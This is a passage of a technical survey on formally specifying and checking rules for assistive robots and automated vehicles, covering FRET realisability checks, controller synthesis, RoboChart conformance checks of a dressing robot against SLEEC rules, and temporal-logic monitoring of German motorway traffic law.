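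According to *Monitoring ROS2* (2022), FRET writes each requirement in two versions of MTL, one that refers only forward in time and one that refers only backward, and then produces code in the programming language Lustre. It also includes a simulator and explains the formula in words and diagrams. The backward version is convenient for checking because a program can test it from the history alone. For a deadline of 30 steps, it forbids any step at which the trigger happened 30 steps ago and no response has come since.

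*Capture, Analyze, Diagnose* (Katis, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) presents FRET's realisability check. The check uses Kind 2, a model checker that relies on an SMT solver and represents many positions with one formula instead of listing them. This allows requirements to include arithmetic. If the check fails, the diagnosis identifies the conflicting requirements and gives a counterexample that the user can simulate. For the curtain rules, the conflicting set would contain all three.

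The tool can also split a large problem into groups of related requirements. Mavridou and colleagues proved that a specification is realisable if each of these groups is. If two groups constrain no outputs in common, the robot can follow a separate strategy for each at the same time. The curtain rules form one group, because `Fall` and `Support` both constrain the call, and `Support` and `Delay` both constrain the curtains.

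### From a hazard analysis to 117 requirements

*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) applies FRET to a robot that identifies a garment, prepares it, approaches the user and helps them put an arm into it. The work started with 146 requirements that earlier researchers had derived from a hazard analysis rather than from ethical principles. The hazards included human errors, such as a user blocking the robot's path, and robot actions that are missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. Many of the requirements still cover the same things as SLEEC rules, such as telling the user what the robot is doing or falling silent when the user speaks.

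Two researchers wrote the FRETISH versions over ten weeks, and an expert on assisted dressing and an expert on FRET checked every one. The researchers spent about ten hours with the dressing expert discussing unclear points. They had to replace several vague terms with numbers, which FRET requires but cannot check for correctness. They based the numbers on the dressing expert's experience from laboratory experiments. "Timely" became 5 ticks in one requirement and 30 seconds in others, and "a high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9.

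The researchers also split some requirements and combined others. One hazard entry, which required the robot to track the user's position, alert the user at a boundary and/or provide an emergency stop, became three requirements. One of these, which makes the robot pause and remind the user to keep still when it detects a potential collision, was identical to a requirement from another hazard. The researchers recorded both hazards so that anyone who later edits the requirement can see each reason for it.

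The result was 117 requirements. This total adds up six categories, and three requirements appear in more than one, so the number of distinct requirements may be slightly lower. The timing words were:

| Timing | When the response must hold | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| immediately | at the same step as the trigger | 44 |
| before | at an earlier step than some other event | 38 |
| always | at every step | 15 |
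| within | by a given number of steps after the trigger | 10 |
| none given | eventually | 4 |
| eventually | at some step from the trigger onwards | 3 |
| after, never, at the first timepoint | (one requirement each) | 3 |

The timings "immediately" and "before" account for 70% of the dressing robot's requirements. Chakraborty and colleagues report that "eventually", "always" and "at the next timepoint" were the most common timings in four earlier case studies reviewed in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025). The difference makes sense for a robot that touches people, since it often has to react to a person at once or check something before it continues. But this pattern comes from one robot, and the researchers don't claim that it holds for others.

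When the robot loses track of the user, it must stop moving "immediately", which in the formula means at the same step. A physical robot takes time to stop, so a design can meet this requirement only if a step is long enough to include braking. Step length also matters for "within 30 seconds", which FRET translates as 30 steps, because the translation is correct only if a step lasts one second.

The requirement that the robot shall perform correct dressing before the dressing is complete allows more than one might expect. In the generated formula, `dressing_complete` must stay false up to and including the first step at which `correct_dressing_performed` is true. A robot that never finishes dressing anyone satisfies this formula. The formula also requires nothing more after the robot has dressed the user correctly once, so if a run covers several days, it doesn't rule out incorrect dressing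 on the second day.

### What the realisability check found

Chakraborty and colleagues ran FRET's realisability check separately on each category of requirements:

| Category | Original requirements | In FRETISH | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and risk mitigation | 48 | 42 | four groups fail at the first step, two timeouts, one crash |
| Communication and decision support | 42 | 35 | failures at the first step, two conflicts |
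| Team capabilities and authority | 34 | 20 | three failures at the first step, several timeouts |
| Information sharing and awareness | 11 | 9 | no problem found |
| Control and coordination | 10 | 10 | several failures at the first step |
| Team performance monitoring | 1 | 1 | no problem found |

A failure at the first step usually means that an assumption about the starting situation is missing. For example, if `dressing_complete` is an input, the environment can make it true at the first step, which breaks the requirement about correct dressing before the robot has done anything. A person would assume that the dressing isn't complete at the start, but the analyst has to state it. These failures appeared in four categories, and the researchers left fixing them to future work.

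Both conflicts involve requirement C02_a, which makes the robot confirm a command immediately if it is ambiguous or risky. Requirement S02 makes the robot use several modes of communication before confirming a spoken command that is incomplete. If a command is both ambiguous and incomplete, C02_a requires confirmation at that step, but S02 allows it only at a later one. A requirement about background noise conflicts with C02_a in the same way.

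C02_a and S02 are real-time consistent, because any history that satisfies both rules can continue with clear and complete commands. They conflict only because the environment chooses the commands. The pair is a practical example of a fault that a realisability check can find but a search for situational conflicts cannot.

S02 includes a probability of more than 0.9, which the check left out because FRET cannot yet test whether probabilistic requirements are realisable. Including the probability would not remove the conflict, since C02_a makes the robot violate S02 every time both conditions hold.

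The proposed repair changes C02_a so that the robot must use several modes of communication before confirming an ambiguous or risky command. The new version no longer requires confirmation, so a robot that never confirms a command would satisfy it. If FRET combines "whenever" and "before" as the formula for correct dressing suggests, the new version also forbids the robot from confirming a command at any step where the command is still ambiguous, although confirmation is presumably how the robot would resolve the ambiguity. The researchers repeated the check after this change but don't report the result.

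Nobody has shown that the whole set of requirements is realisable. The check had timeouts and a crash, and it covered each category only on its own. Requirements in different categories can constrain the same output. For example, two categories contain the same requirement about stopping audio feedback when the user speaks. The theorem about splitting a specification doesn't apply to categories that share outputs in this way, so conflicts between them could remain undetected.

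### Building a controller from the constraints

A winning strategy is also a plan for the robot's controller, so a program that solves the game can also produce the controller, which is called *controller synthesis*. *Controller Synthesis for Golog Programs over Finite Domains with Metric Temporal Constraints* (Hofmann and Lakemeyer, 2021) applies this to Golog, a language for programming robots with high-level actions such as moving to a table and picking up an object. These programs leave out hardware details. The synthesised controller follows the program and adds actions, such as calibrating the arm, so that each run satisfies a set of MTL constraints.

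The method assumes that the program has finitely many objects and actions, always ends and contains no timing of its own. The starting situation must also be fully known, which it was not for the dressing requirements. The robot chooses when to start an action, but its surroundings determine when the action ends. This would suit a dressing robot, which can begin to guide an arm into a sleeve but can't fully control how long the user takes.

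Whether a controller exists is decidable under these assumptions. Hofmann and Lakemeyer translate the program into a timed automaton and use a 2006 theorem by Bouyer, Bozzelli and Chevalier. Finite traces matter here, as they do for the satisfiability of MTL. The theorem also fixes the controller's clocks in advance, including their number, their precision and the longest time they can test. A negative answer therefore rules out only controllers with those clocks. The controller must not block any input or bring the run to a dead end, so it can't meet the requirements by stopping everything.

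*Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (Hofmann, 2023) gives an algorithm that works directly on Golog programs. It builds a tree of possible runs and ends a branch when the run breaks a constraint, when nothing more can happen, or when the branch reaches a position that can lead only to violations that an earlier position on the branch could also lead to. Every branch ends after finitely many steps. The algorithm then works back from the ends of the branches and marks a position as good if the controller can ensure that only good positions follow.

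In one test, a robot had to drive to an object and grasp it, with its camera on for at least one second before the grasp. Driving took between one and two seconds, and starting the camera took one second. Under the controller, the robot sets off first, then starts the camera before or after it arrives, depending on how long the drive takes. Even in this small problem, the controller needs a separate branch for each difference in duration that matters.

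Hofmann concludes that the approach does not scale well, and also offers a faster method for a fixed sequence of actions. The faster method assumes that the robot controls every action, including when each one ends, and uses UPPAAL, an established program for analysing timed automata. For a plan of 50 actions, it took 0.54 seconds with constraints on the camera system alone, and 41.7 seconds when constraints on the gripper and communication with four machines were added. For a plan of 300 actions with camera and gripper constraints, it took 53.1 seconds.

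UPPAAL's maturity explains some of the difference in speed, but the assumption also means the problem is no longer a game. The program only has to find one run that satisfies the constraints, and it can choose convenient durations for all the actions. A dressing plan made this way could miss a deadline because the user needed longer to put an arm into a sleeve than the plan allowed.

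## Verifying the design of a dressing robot against its rules

Controller synthesis is still too slow for many robots, so engineers often design the controller themselves and check it afterwards. Getir Yaman and colleagues ran such a conformance check on a robot that helps a physically impaired person put on a gown or coat at home. The robot also detects falls with a smart watch and visual sensors, can call a support operator, and controls the curtains. It has to follow SLEEC rules, unlike the robot in the previous section, whose requirements Chakraborty and colleagues took from a hazard analysis. Four of its rules are:

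```
Finish   when DressingStarted and userUnderDressed
         then DressingComplete within 2 minutes
         unless roomTemperature < 19
           then DressingComplete within 90 seconds
         unless roomTemperature < 17
           then DressingComplete within 60 seconds

Curtain  when CurtainOpenRqt
         then CurtainsOpened within 60 seconds
         unless userUnderDressed
           then RefuseRequest within 30 seconds
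         unless userDistressed > medium
           then CurtainsOpened within 60 seconds

Fall     when UserFallen
         then SupportCalled within 1 minute
         unless not assentToSupportCalls
         unless emergency

Retry    when DressingAbandoned
         then RetryAgreed within 2 minutes
         otherwise {SupportCalled
                    unless not assentToSupportCalls}
```

In `Retry`, the braces make the defeater apply only to the fallback. If the user doesn't agree to another attempt within two minutes, the robot must call support, provided the user assents to the call.

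### A state machine with clocks

The design is written in RoboChart, a state-machine notation for robot control software. A state machine is in one state at a time, such as waiting or dressing, and *transitions* move it between states. Roboticists already draw state machines as diagrams, but *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (2023) points out that these diagrams usually have no precise meaning and treat time only informally. Every RoboChart diagram has an exact mathematical meaning, so a program can check it.

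A RoboChart model separates the software from the hardware. The hardware appears as a *robotic platform*, which lists the events, operations and variables that the software can use. The software consists of controllers, each with one or more state machines that run in parallel. A transition can have a trigger, a condition and an action, and a state can have actions that run on entry, while the state is active or on exit.

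The diagram uses clocks to express timing. Windsor and Cavalcanti's *RoboCert* gives the example of a robot that turns away from obstacles. The transition that starts the turn is marked `#T`, which resets a clock called T. The condition for ending the turn uses `since(T)`, the number of time units since the reset. A designer can also make a machine wait for a fixed time, or set a deadline for an event.

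Two of the dressing robot's state machines matter for the rules. One of them handles dressing:

| State | What the robot does | How it leaves the state |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | waits | `DressingStarted` occurs |
| Dressing | reads the room temperature and dresses the user | dressing finishes, or `DressingAbandoned` occurs |
| Abandoned | seeks agreement to try again | the user agrees, or more than two minutes pass without agreement |

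If the two minutes pass without agreement, the machine decides whether to call support and returns to Idle. Whenever it leaves the Dressing state, it outputs `DressingComplete`, even if the robot has given up.

The other machine responds to falls and curtain requests. After a fall, it decides whether to call support, then opens the curtains. Both machines use the same operation for this decision.

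### From the diagram to a process

Engineers draw RoboChart models in a program called RoboTool, which also translates them automatically. As Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, explain, a model has an untimed translation in CSP and a timed one in tock-CSP, the process algebra that defines the rules. Rules with time windows need the timed version. Simplified, the support decision becomes:

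```
Decide = 0 ◀ (assentToSupportCalls?a →
              if a then Call else Skip)

Call   = 0 ◀ (CallSupport →
              (60 ◀ (SupportCalled → Skip)))
```

`CallSupport` starts the call, and `SupportCalled` reports that it has gone through. The limit of 60 tocks, or one minute, comes from an extra requirement that the design engineer followed. The response part of `Retry` is also a process:

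```
Response = (RetryAgreed → Skip) ▵120 Fallback

Fallback = 0 ◀ (assentToSupportCalls?a →
                if a then (SupportCalled → Skip)
                else Skip)
```

For the first 120 tocks after `DressingAbandoned`, this process allows `RetryAgreed` but not `SupportCalled`.

### The check, step by step

The engineer first matches the names in the rule to those in the design. `Retry` uses the events `DressingAbandoned`, `RetryAgreed` and `SupportCalled`, and the design has all three. If the design lacks an event that a rule uses, Getir Yaman and colleagues leave that rule out of the check.

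The next step removes from each trace of the design every event that the rule doesn't mention, apart from tocks. This lets the robot do other things, such as open the curtains, without breaking `Retry`. For example, the design allows this trace, in which everything happens within the same second:

`UserFallen`, `DressingStarted`, `assentToSupportCalls.true`, `CallSupport`, `roomTemperature.−2`, `DressingAbandoned`, `SupportCalled`

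For `Fall`, only `UserFallen` and `SupportCalled` remain, and for `Retry`, only `DressingAbandoned` and `SupportCalled`.

Measures need separate treatment because, as Calinescu and colleagues explain, standard definitions of conformance can't distinguish what a robot does from how it learns about its surroundings. A rule about temperature shouldn't require the robot to have its own thermometer if it can get the information another way. The check therefore ignores extra readings and the order in which the design reads its measures, but the values must agree with those in the rule.

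FDR, the program that SLEECVAL uses to find conflicts, then tests for refinement. Let *E* be the rule's events together with `tock`, and let *t* ↾ *E* be the trace *t* without any other events. The design conforms to the rule if, for every trace *t* of the design, the rule's process has a trace *u* with the same measure values and

*t* ↾ *E* = *u* ↾ *E*.

If the design's program ends, the definition lets time continue, so that ending is not a violation in itself.

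*Toolkit for specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes SLEEC-TK, a tool that automates these steps. The engineer writes one assertion for each rule, and the tool reports which pass. In the paper's example, a home-care robot, the file also contains assertions that the model is deterministic and never deadlocks. The deadlock check is important because no deadline can expire once time stops in the model, and the model might pass for that reason alone.

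### The rule that the design breaks

The dressing robot's design fails `Retry`, and FDR's counterexample is the trace above up to `DressingAbandoned`. The user falls and assents to a call, and the robot starts calling. Meanwhile, the other machine has started a dressing attempt, which then ends early. The design then requires `SupportCalled` within 60 seconds, but `Retry` forbids it for 120 seconds.

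The same trace satisfies `Fall`, since the call goes through within a minute of the fall. It doesn't break `Retry` either, if that rule is read as ordinary English. `Retry` specifies what the robot must do if the user doesn't agree to another attempt, and it doesn't ban calling support for another reason. The ban comes from the convention that a process waiting for one response blocks the other events in its rule, which can also produce false conflicts among the drone's rules. As a result, a prompt call for a fallen person counts as a violation.

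Getir Yaman and colleagues treat the violation as real, and describe `Retry` as requiring a two-minute delay. A domain expert agreed that the one-minute deadline was too strict, so they recommend relaxing it in the design. They don't report a second check, but one can work out from their definitions what it would find. Suppose the fall, the start of the call and the abandoned dressing all happen at second 0, the situation is not an emergency, and the user never agrees to try again:

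| Design | When the call can go through | `Fall` (by second 60) | `Retry` (not before second 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| original, 60-second deadline | 0 to 60 | kept | broken |
| relaxed, 180-second deadline | 0 to 180 | broken by calls after second 60 | broken by calls before second 120 |
| call held back for two minutes | from 120 | broken | kept |

Relaxing the deadline still lets the call go through after ten seconds, so `Retry` fails as before. It also allows calls that are too late for `Fall`.

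Under this reading, the rules are unrealisable, meaning that no design could keep both. The robot will always break a rule if the user falls just after an abandoned dressing attempt, there is no emergency, and the user assents to a call but doesn't agree to another attempt. The conflict check missed this because `RetryAgreed` could always end the two-minute wait in the model. The user decides whether that happens, and may not want to try the coat again just after a fall.

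A better repair would give the two kinds of call different names. `Fall` could keep `SupportCalled`, while the fallback in `Retry` would use a new event, `DressingHelpCalled`. Calls about falls would then no longer affect the check of `Retry`, and this counterexample would disappear. The design currently makes both calls through the same operation, so the engineers would also have to separate them there before running the check again.

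Other counterexamples do show a fault in the design. In the one from the first section, a care robot's errand delays its emergency call.

### Results and running times

Getir Yaman and colleagues also checked the firefighting drone, for which they had designed a simpler state machine:

| | Dressing robot | Firefighting drone |
|---|---|---|
| Rules after revision | 16 | 9 |
| Rules checked against the design | 5 | 2 |
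| Passed | 4 | 1 |
| Failed | 1 | 1 |
| Time | 863 seconds for four rules | 14 seconds |

The drone's design failed a rule that applies when the battery becomes critical. The drone should normally go home, but if a person is nearby and the temperature is above a set maximum, it should sound its alarm instead. As designed, it goes home without checking again whether anyone is there.

Checking the dressing robot against the four rules above took a little over 14 minutes, which is acceptable for a check that engineers run before deployment. The paper doesn't give a time for each rule or the number of states for either robot, so these results provide little evidence about how the method would handle a larger design. Getir Yaman and colleagues expect the size of the design to matter most, because each check involves only one rule. They also note that FDR is not optimised for timed models, and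 suggest theorem proving as an alternative, which uses logical arguments instead of exploring every state.

The check left out 11 of the dressing robot's 16 rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues had encouraged the experts to imagine additional capabilities, and many of the rules relied on them. Leaving a rule out is harmless if the design can never trigger it. But one rule the paper classifies as not relevant is triggered by `DressingStarted` and requires a particular kind of clothing, depending on the user's preference and gender. This design can start dressing someone but has no event for choosing the clothing, so the robot could trigger the rule without being able to follow it, and the problem wouldn't appear in the verification report.

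### What the four passes mean

A pass covers every trace of the model, including unusual ones such as a run in which the room is at −2 °C. But it shows only that this model satisfies the rule as written, and three of the published passes are less reassuring than they look.

The design passes `Finish`, but this does not guarantee that an underdressed user will be dressed quickly in a cold room, because the machine outputs `DressingComplete` even when it abandons the attempt. A robot that gave up after five seconds would satisfy the rule and leave the user cold. The engineers could fix this by outputting `DressingComplete` only when dressing succeeds, but an abandoned attempt could then break the rule, and they would need to decide what should happen in that case.

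`Fall` has a fault in its defeaters. Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the robot needs the user's assent to call support, except in an emergency. But `unless emergency` has no response of its own, and the last defeater whose condition holds takes priority, so in an emergency the rule requires nothing, even if a badly injured person asks for a call. The stakeholders could fix this by adding `then SupportCalled within 1 minute` to the last clause. The design would then probably violate the rule, because the paper describes its decision to call as depending only on assent.

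The pass for `Curtain` is puzzling because the design described in the paper's text should fail. In that description, the machine refuses a request if the user is underdressed or highly distressed, but the rule requires the opposite for a highly distressed user. The text may misdescribe the diagram, but someone should resolve the discrepancy before relying on the result.

If a rule sets no deadline for an action, the check also cannot detect that the action never happened. The support call at the end of `Retry` has no deadline, so a robot that never called support after a failed dressing attempt would pass. Similarly, the drone's program ends without sending the drone home if the battery becomes critical before recording starts, and the check would not catch this because the rule that requires `GoHome` has no deadline.

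### From the model to the robot

A correct rule and a correct design don't guarantee that the physical robot will behave as required. In the model, `UserFallen` occurs when the software detects a fall. If the user isn't wearing the smart watch and the visual sensors miss the fall, the event never occurs. The robot's trace then satisfies `Fall` even though the robot does nothing to help the user.

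Learned components, such as speech recognition, appear in the model only through the values they produce. FDR can try every value within the chosen range, so it can show that the software reacts correctly to each one. Showing that the values are accurate requires separate tests, for example with recordings of real falls and of people with different voices.

The model also assumes that a measure is available immediately, whereas asking a user for assent takes time. Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent may remain valid for days or weeks, while a robot processes sensor data in fractions of a second. The engineers have to decide how often to update each measure, and a poor choice could leave the robot acting on consent the user has withdrawn.

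The verification also assumes that the real robot will match the model's timing. The model represents the physical work of dressing by the time it can take, and a user with a stiff shoulder may need longer. `Fall` passes because the model doesn't let time advance past the 60-second limit in the support decision until the call has gone through, but a real telephone connection can take longer. Someone therefore has to measure how long calls take and decide what the robot should do if one fails.

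The program on the robot may differ from the design. Calinescu and colleagues note that existing tools can generate code from a verified RoboChart model, for simulation or for the robot itself. This avoids mistakes in coding the design by hand, as long as the generator is correct and nobody edits the code afterwards. Simulation can test some of the physical assumptions, and the University of York's *Robot-assisted dressing* page provides a physical model for the Gazebo simulator alongside the RoboChart model. But a simulation covers only the runs that someone tries, and Calinescu and colleagues say that formally linking simulations to SLEEC rules needs more research.

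### Checking details that the rules leave out

A SLEEC rule describes what people can expect of the robot, but engineers also need to check how its parts work together. Windsor and Cavalcanti designed RoboCert to specify these interactions. It uses *sequence diagrams*, a familiar notation that shows the messages between components, with time running down the page. RoboCert adds deadlines, waits and an "until" block, which allows any messages from a chosen set until something specific happens.

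One of the diagrams covers the robot that avoids obstacles. It allows any messages until the robot detects an obstacle. The software must then send the command to turn before any time passes, without sending any other movement command first. The diagram is *universal*, meaning it describes all the behaviour the design may show. An *existential* diagram describes behaviour that should be possible, such as a successful turn.

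For the dressing robot, an engineer could require the software to order `CallSupport` within one second of learning that the user has fallen and assents. This requirement would cover the part of the response that the software controls. A separate requirement on the telephone connection would cover the time to establish the call.

RoboCert can compare a design with a diagram in two ways. The "traces" comparison checks only which sequences the design can produce, including tocks, much like the check for SLEEC rules. The stricter "timed" comparison also checks what the design can refuse to do. The engineer can mark a message as "hot", which means the design must be ready to accept it at any time once it reaches that point. This could reveal a design that sometimes fails to respond to the user's request to stop, a fault the traces comparison may miss.

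### Verification results as evidence

Because a pass depends on so many assumptions, it is more useful as part of an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system has a property such as safety. Yan and colleagues use Goal Structuring Notation, in which a main goal branches into smaller goals until evidence can support each one directly. The notation also has a place to record assumptions. For the dressing robot, part of an argument could look like this:

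| Goal | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The software orders a call when it learns of a fall and the user assents | a timed check of the RoboChart model |
| The robot detects falls reliably | tests of the smart watch and visual sensors |
| The call goes through within a minute | measurements of the telephone connection |
| The robot runs the verified design | code generated from the model, with a record of any edits |

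The model check supports only the first goal, so the table makes it clear what other evidence the developers still need.

Yan and colleagues automatically generate evidence from formal checks. An engineer writes each requirement in structured English using templates. A generator turns it into a formal assertion, which the appropriate tool checks against the RoboChart model. The tools are FDR for timed behaviour, PRISM for probabilities, and the theorem prover Isabelle. Another program then adds the results to the assurance case.

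This makes the evidence easier to keep up to date. In many projects, engineers run the formal checks separately and only cite the results in the assurance case, so a design change doesn't trigger a new check. With Yan and colleagues' approach, the update can be fully automatic unless the requirements change, in which case someone has to restate them in the structured language.

Their case studies are a robot that removes screws, a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle, a mail-delivery robot and a high-voltage controller. None is a dressing robot with SLEEC rules. The automation also depends on someone updating the model. If a care provider changes its telephone service and calls take longer to connect, a check of the old RoboChart model will still pass.

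## Monitoring traffic law in automated vehicles

A monitor checks the trace of the running robot, so it can reveal that a telephone service has become slower since the engineers built the model, which model checking can't do. Traffic law is a useful test of monitoring because the rules already exist and researchers can try a monitor on recordings of real traffic.

In *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Schirmer (2026) places monitoring between testing, which covers only selected situations, and formal verification, which scales badly for machines that move through the physical world. A tool can generate a monitor's code from a formal rule.

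### Three verdicts

Consider a simple motorway rule: when another vehicle cuts in too closely, the automated car must restore a safe distance within three seconds. Here is what a monitor would report during one drive:

| Second | What happens | Verdict on the latest cut-in | Verdict on the whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the drive begins | none yet | undecided |
| 10 | a van cuts in | undecided | undecided |
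| 12 | the car has restored the distance | kept | undecided |
| 20 | a lorry cuts in | undecided | undecided |
| just after 23 | the car is still too close | broken | broken |
| 30 | the car has restored the distance | broken | broken |

The monitor can evaluate each cut-in within three seconds, the rule's horizon. It reported success after two seconds because the car had already done what the rule required, but it had to wait the full three seconds to report failure.

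While the drive continues, the last column can change from "undecided" to "broken" but never to "kept", because another vehicle might cut in. A monitor can therefore detect a violation of "the car always responds in time" during the drive, but it can confirm the rule only when the drive ends. If the drive had ended at second 15, the verdict on the whole rule would have been "kept". All nine motorway rules described below also begin with "always", so a monitor cannot confirm them during a drive either.

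After second 23, the whole-rule verdict stays "broken" however well the car drives. A developer who wants to know how often the car fails therefore needs the separate verdict for each cut-in.

Without the three-second limit, the verdict on the whole rule would stay "undecided" for the entire drive, because the vehicle could always still comply later.

### From a German traffic law to a formula

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) translates rules for German motorways into MTL. It draws on the German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. The paper first restates each rule precisely in ordinary language, so that lawyers can review it, and then turns it into a formula.

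One provision, § 4(1) StVO, concerns the distance to the vehicle ahead. In the English translation in *SanDRA* (2025), which uses the same rule to check driving decisions made by a large language model, the distance must generally be large enough to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, and Maierhofer and colleagues specify one. If another vehicle cuts in, the automated car has a fixed time to restore the distance. With their value of three seconds, the formula is:

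always ((the other vehicle is in the same lane and in front, and not once[0, 3] (it starts to cut in)) implies the car keeps a safe distance)

The operator "once[0, 3]" is true if something happened in the past three seconds. A cut-in starts when the other vehicle is cutting in now but was not at the previous step.

This formula differs from the ordinary-language rule in two ways. First, it suspends the duty for three seconds instead of requiring the car to restore the distance gradually, so a car that accelerated towards the van during that time would not violate it. Second, each new cut-in by the same vehicle restarts the three seconds, so a van that weaves back and forth across the lane marking could suspend the duty for much longer.

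"Large enough" also needs a definition. If the automated car drives at speed *v* and the vehicle ahead at speed *u*, the safe distance is

*v*²/(2*a*) − *u*²/(2*b*) + *vt*,

where *a* and *b* are the strongest braking of the car and of the vehicle ahead, and *t* is the car's reaction time. The first term is the car's braking distance, the second is that of the vehicle ahead, and the third is how far the car travels before it reacts. Maierhofer and colleagues use 10 m/s² for *a*, 10.5 m/s² for *b* and 0.3 seconds for *t*. If both vehicles drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 metres. If the car drives at 36 m/s and the vehicle ahead at 25 m/s, it is about 46 metres.

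### Where vague words became numbers

Maierhofer and colleagues explain that traffic rules are usually imprecise because courts must be able to judge cases with little evidence. Automated vehicles record the scene around them, so their makers can apply much more precise rules. The researchers had to choose numbers for several vague terms:

| Ordinary wording | Number in the test |
|---|---|
| the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly | at up to 10.5 m/s² |
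| braking abruptly with no vehicle ahead | harder than 2 m/s² |
| congestion | at least three vehicles ahead in the lane, each at 10 km/h or less |
| only slightly faster than a vehicle on the left | less than 20 km/h faster |
| so slow that it impedes traffic | at least 54 km/h below the speed the car could drive |

These values are user-defined, and changing them can change whether a gap counts as a violation. With both vehicles travelling at 30 m/s, a gap of 20 metres is safe under the formula. If the reaction time were one second, the formula would require about 32 metres, so the same gap would be a violation. A lawyer reviewing the rule therefore has to check these values as well as the wording.

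The definitions can also contain mistakes. The published definition of unnecessary braking uses "implies" where it needs "and", so braking is unnecessary if slowing down *implies* that one of two conditions holds. A car that isn't slowing down satisfies this automatically, so it would count as braking unnecessarily. The speed requirement discussed in the section on realisability has the same mistake. Since 95% of vehicles passed this rule in the test below, the program presumably used the correct version.

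### Rules that look backward and rules that look ahead

The safe-distance formula refers only to the present and the past, so a monitor can evaluate it immediately at every step. A monitor may have to wait before it can evaluate a rule that refers to the future. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) presents a monitoring library that can translate a rule with a finite horizon into one that refers only to the present and the past, by postponing the evaluation until the end of the horizon, when the necessary information is available.

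This delay costs nothing when a robot misses a deadline, since nobody could have known earlier. For a ban, it can matter a great deal. Suppose the firefighting drone from earlier sections sounds its alarm and flies home ten seconds later, although it must stay away for five minutes. Translated in this way, the ban would produce a verdict only after the full five minutes, 290 seconds after the violation. An engineer can avoid the delay by rewriting the ban as

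always (GoHome implies not once[0, 300] SoundAlarm),

which has the same meaning but lets the monitor report the flight home at once.

The formula for another motorway rule looks ahead without a time limit. The rule forbids a car to move into the rightmost lane if a vehicle ahead is about to enter the motorway from an access ramp. The formula expresses "about to enter" as "eventually on the main carriageway", and it forbids the car to be in the rightmost lane at any later time if it is in another lane now. This works well for a recording of a few seconds, but on a continuing drive the formula would also forbid a move into the rightmost lane an hour later. Using the rule in a moving car would require adding time windows, for example of ten seconds.

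### The test on recorded traffic

Maierhofer and colleagues tested the formulas on more than 2,500 vehicle trajectories, each several seconds long. Most came from highD, a set of recordings that drones made above German motorways. The share of vehicles that kept each rule was:

| Rule | Vehicles that kept it |
|---|---|
| safe distance | 62.92% |
| no unnecessary braking | 94.93% |
| speed limits | 77.92% |
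| not impeding traffic | 99.79% |
| no stopping | 100% |
| not driving faster than traffic on the left | 99.17% |
| no reversing or U-turns | 100% |
| emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| all eight rules | 36.56% |

The violation rates for the individual rules add up to 65.27%, and 63.44% of vehicles broke at least one rule, so few vehicles can have broken more than one. This is plausible, since a driver close behind another vehicle often has no room to speed.

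These results describe ordinary traffic rather than automated cars. They may also overstate how often drivers kept a safe distance, because a reaction time of 0.3 seconds is very short for a human. Nobody in the recordings stopped, reversed or drove in congestion, so the fact that every vehicle kept three of the rules shows only that the monitor raises no false alarms in such traffic. The test shows that a program can apply the formulas to real traffic, but the researchers didn't compare its verdicts with those of a court or a legal expert, so it doesn't show that a court would reach the same conclusions.

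*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, extends the same approach from motorways to intersections with traffic lights, signs or neither.

### Monitors from 2026

In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) put a monitor in real automated cars. They argue that writing traffic law in formal logic takes too much expert labour and is costly to update when the law changes. Their method instead uses a language model to find the provisions that apply to a situation and derive what the car must and must not do. It relies on 310 Chinese provisions, which they linked to a catalogue of road features such as T-intersections and work zones.

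The monitor ran in 20 automated driving systems at a Chinese competition, where the cars faced 15 situations on real roads with virtual traffic. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at crossings, and 85% crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. Experts checked the monitor's results and found them accurate, which is stronger evidence than the motorway study offers. However, the researchers designed the situations to provoke violations, so the rates don't show how often these systems break the law in ordinary driving.

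The derived requirements are also less reliable than the field results suggest. On a separate set of recorded situations, the overlap between their wording and that of requirements written by hand was 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores were about twice those of the best competing method, but someone would still need to review the requirements before using them to enforce the law. An MTL formula takes longer to write, but a reviewer can see exactly what it requires.

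Simulation tests also need to measure compliance with traffic law separately. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) provides automatic checkers for the rules behind 34 traffic signs. In its tests, current driving software could comply poorly with these rules even when it did well on standard measures such as the collision rate.

*MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking what a car is about to do, whereas all the monitors above check what it has already done. The method forecasts the next few seconds for each choice the car could make and gives a separate verdict for each. The example rule requires the car to always be more than two seconds from a collision with a vehicle in front.

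The car approaches a fork at 5 m/s, with its front bumper 5 metres from the end of its lane. A vehicle in the left lane also drives at 5 m/s, while one in the right lane drives at 2 m/s and has its rear bumper 0.5 metres beyond the fork. If the car goes right, it closes a gap of 5.5 metres at 3 m/s and would collide after about 1.8 seconds, so going right breaks the rule. If it goes left, the gap stays constant and the rule holds.

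One check takes less than a millisecond, which is fast enough to run while driving. However, the verdicts depend on the forecast, which assumes that other vehicles keep their current acceleration. If the vehicle on the left braked, the choice judged safe could lead to a collision.

### Measuring how far a car is from breaking a rule

A car that leaves 50 metres to spare gets the same verdict, "kept", as one that leaves five centimetres. *Signal temporal logic* (STL), the logic for numerical signals introduced earlier, can measure the difference with a *robustness score*. The score is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if the trace violates it, and its size shows by how much.

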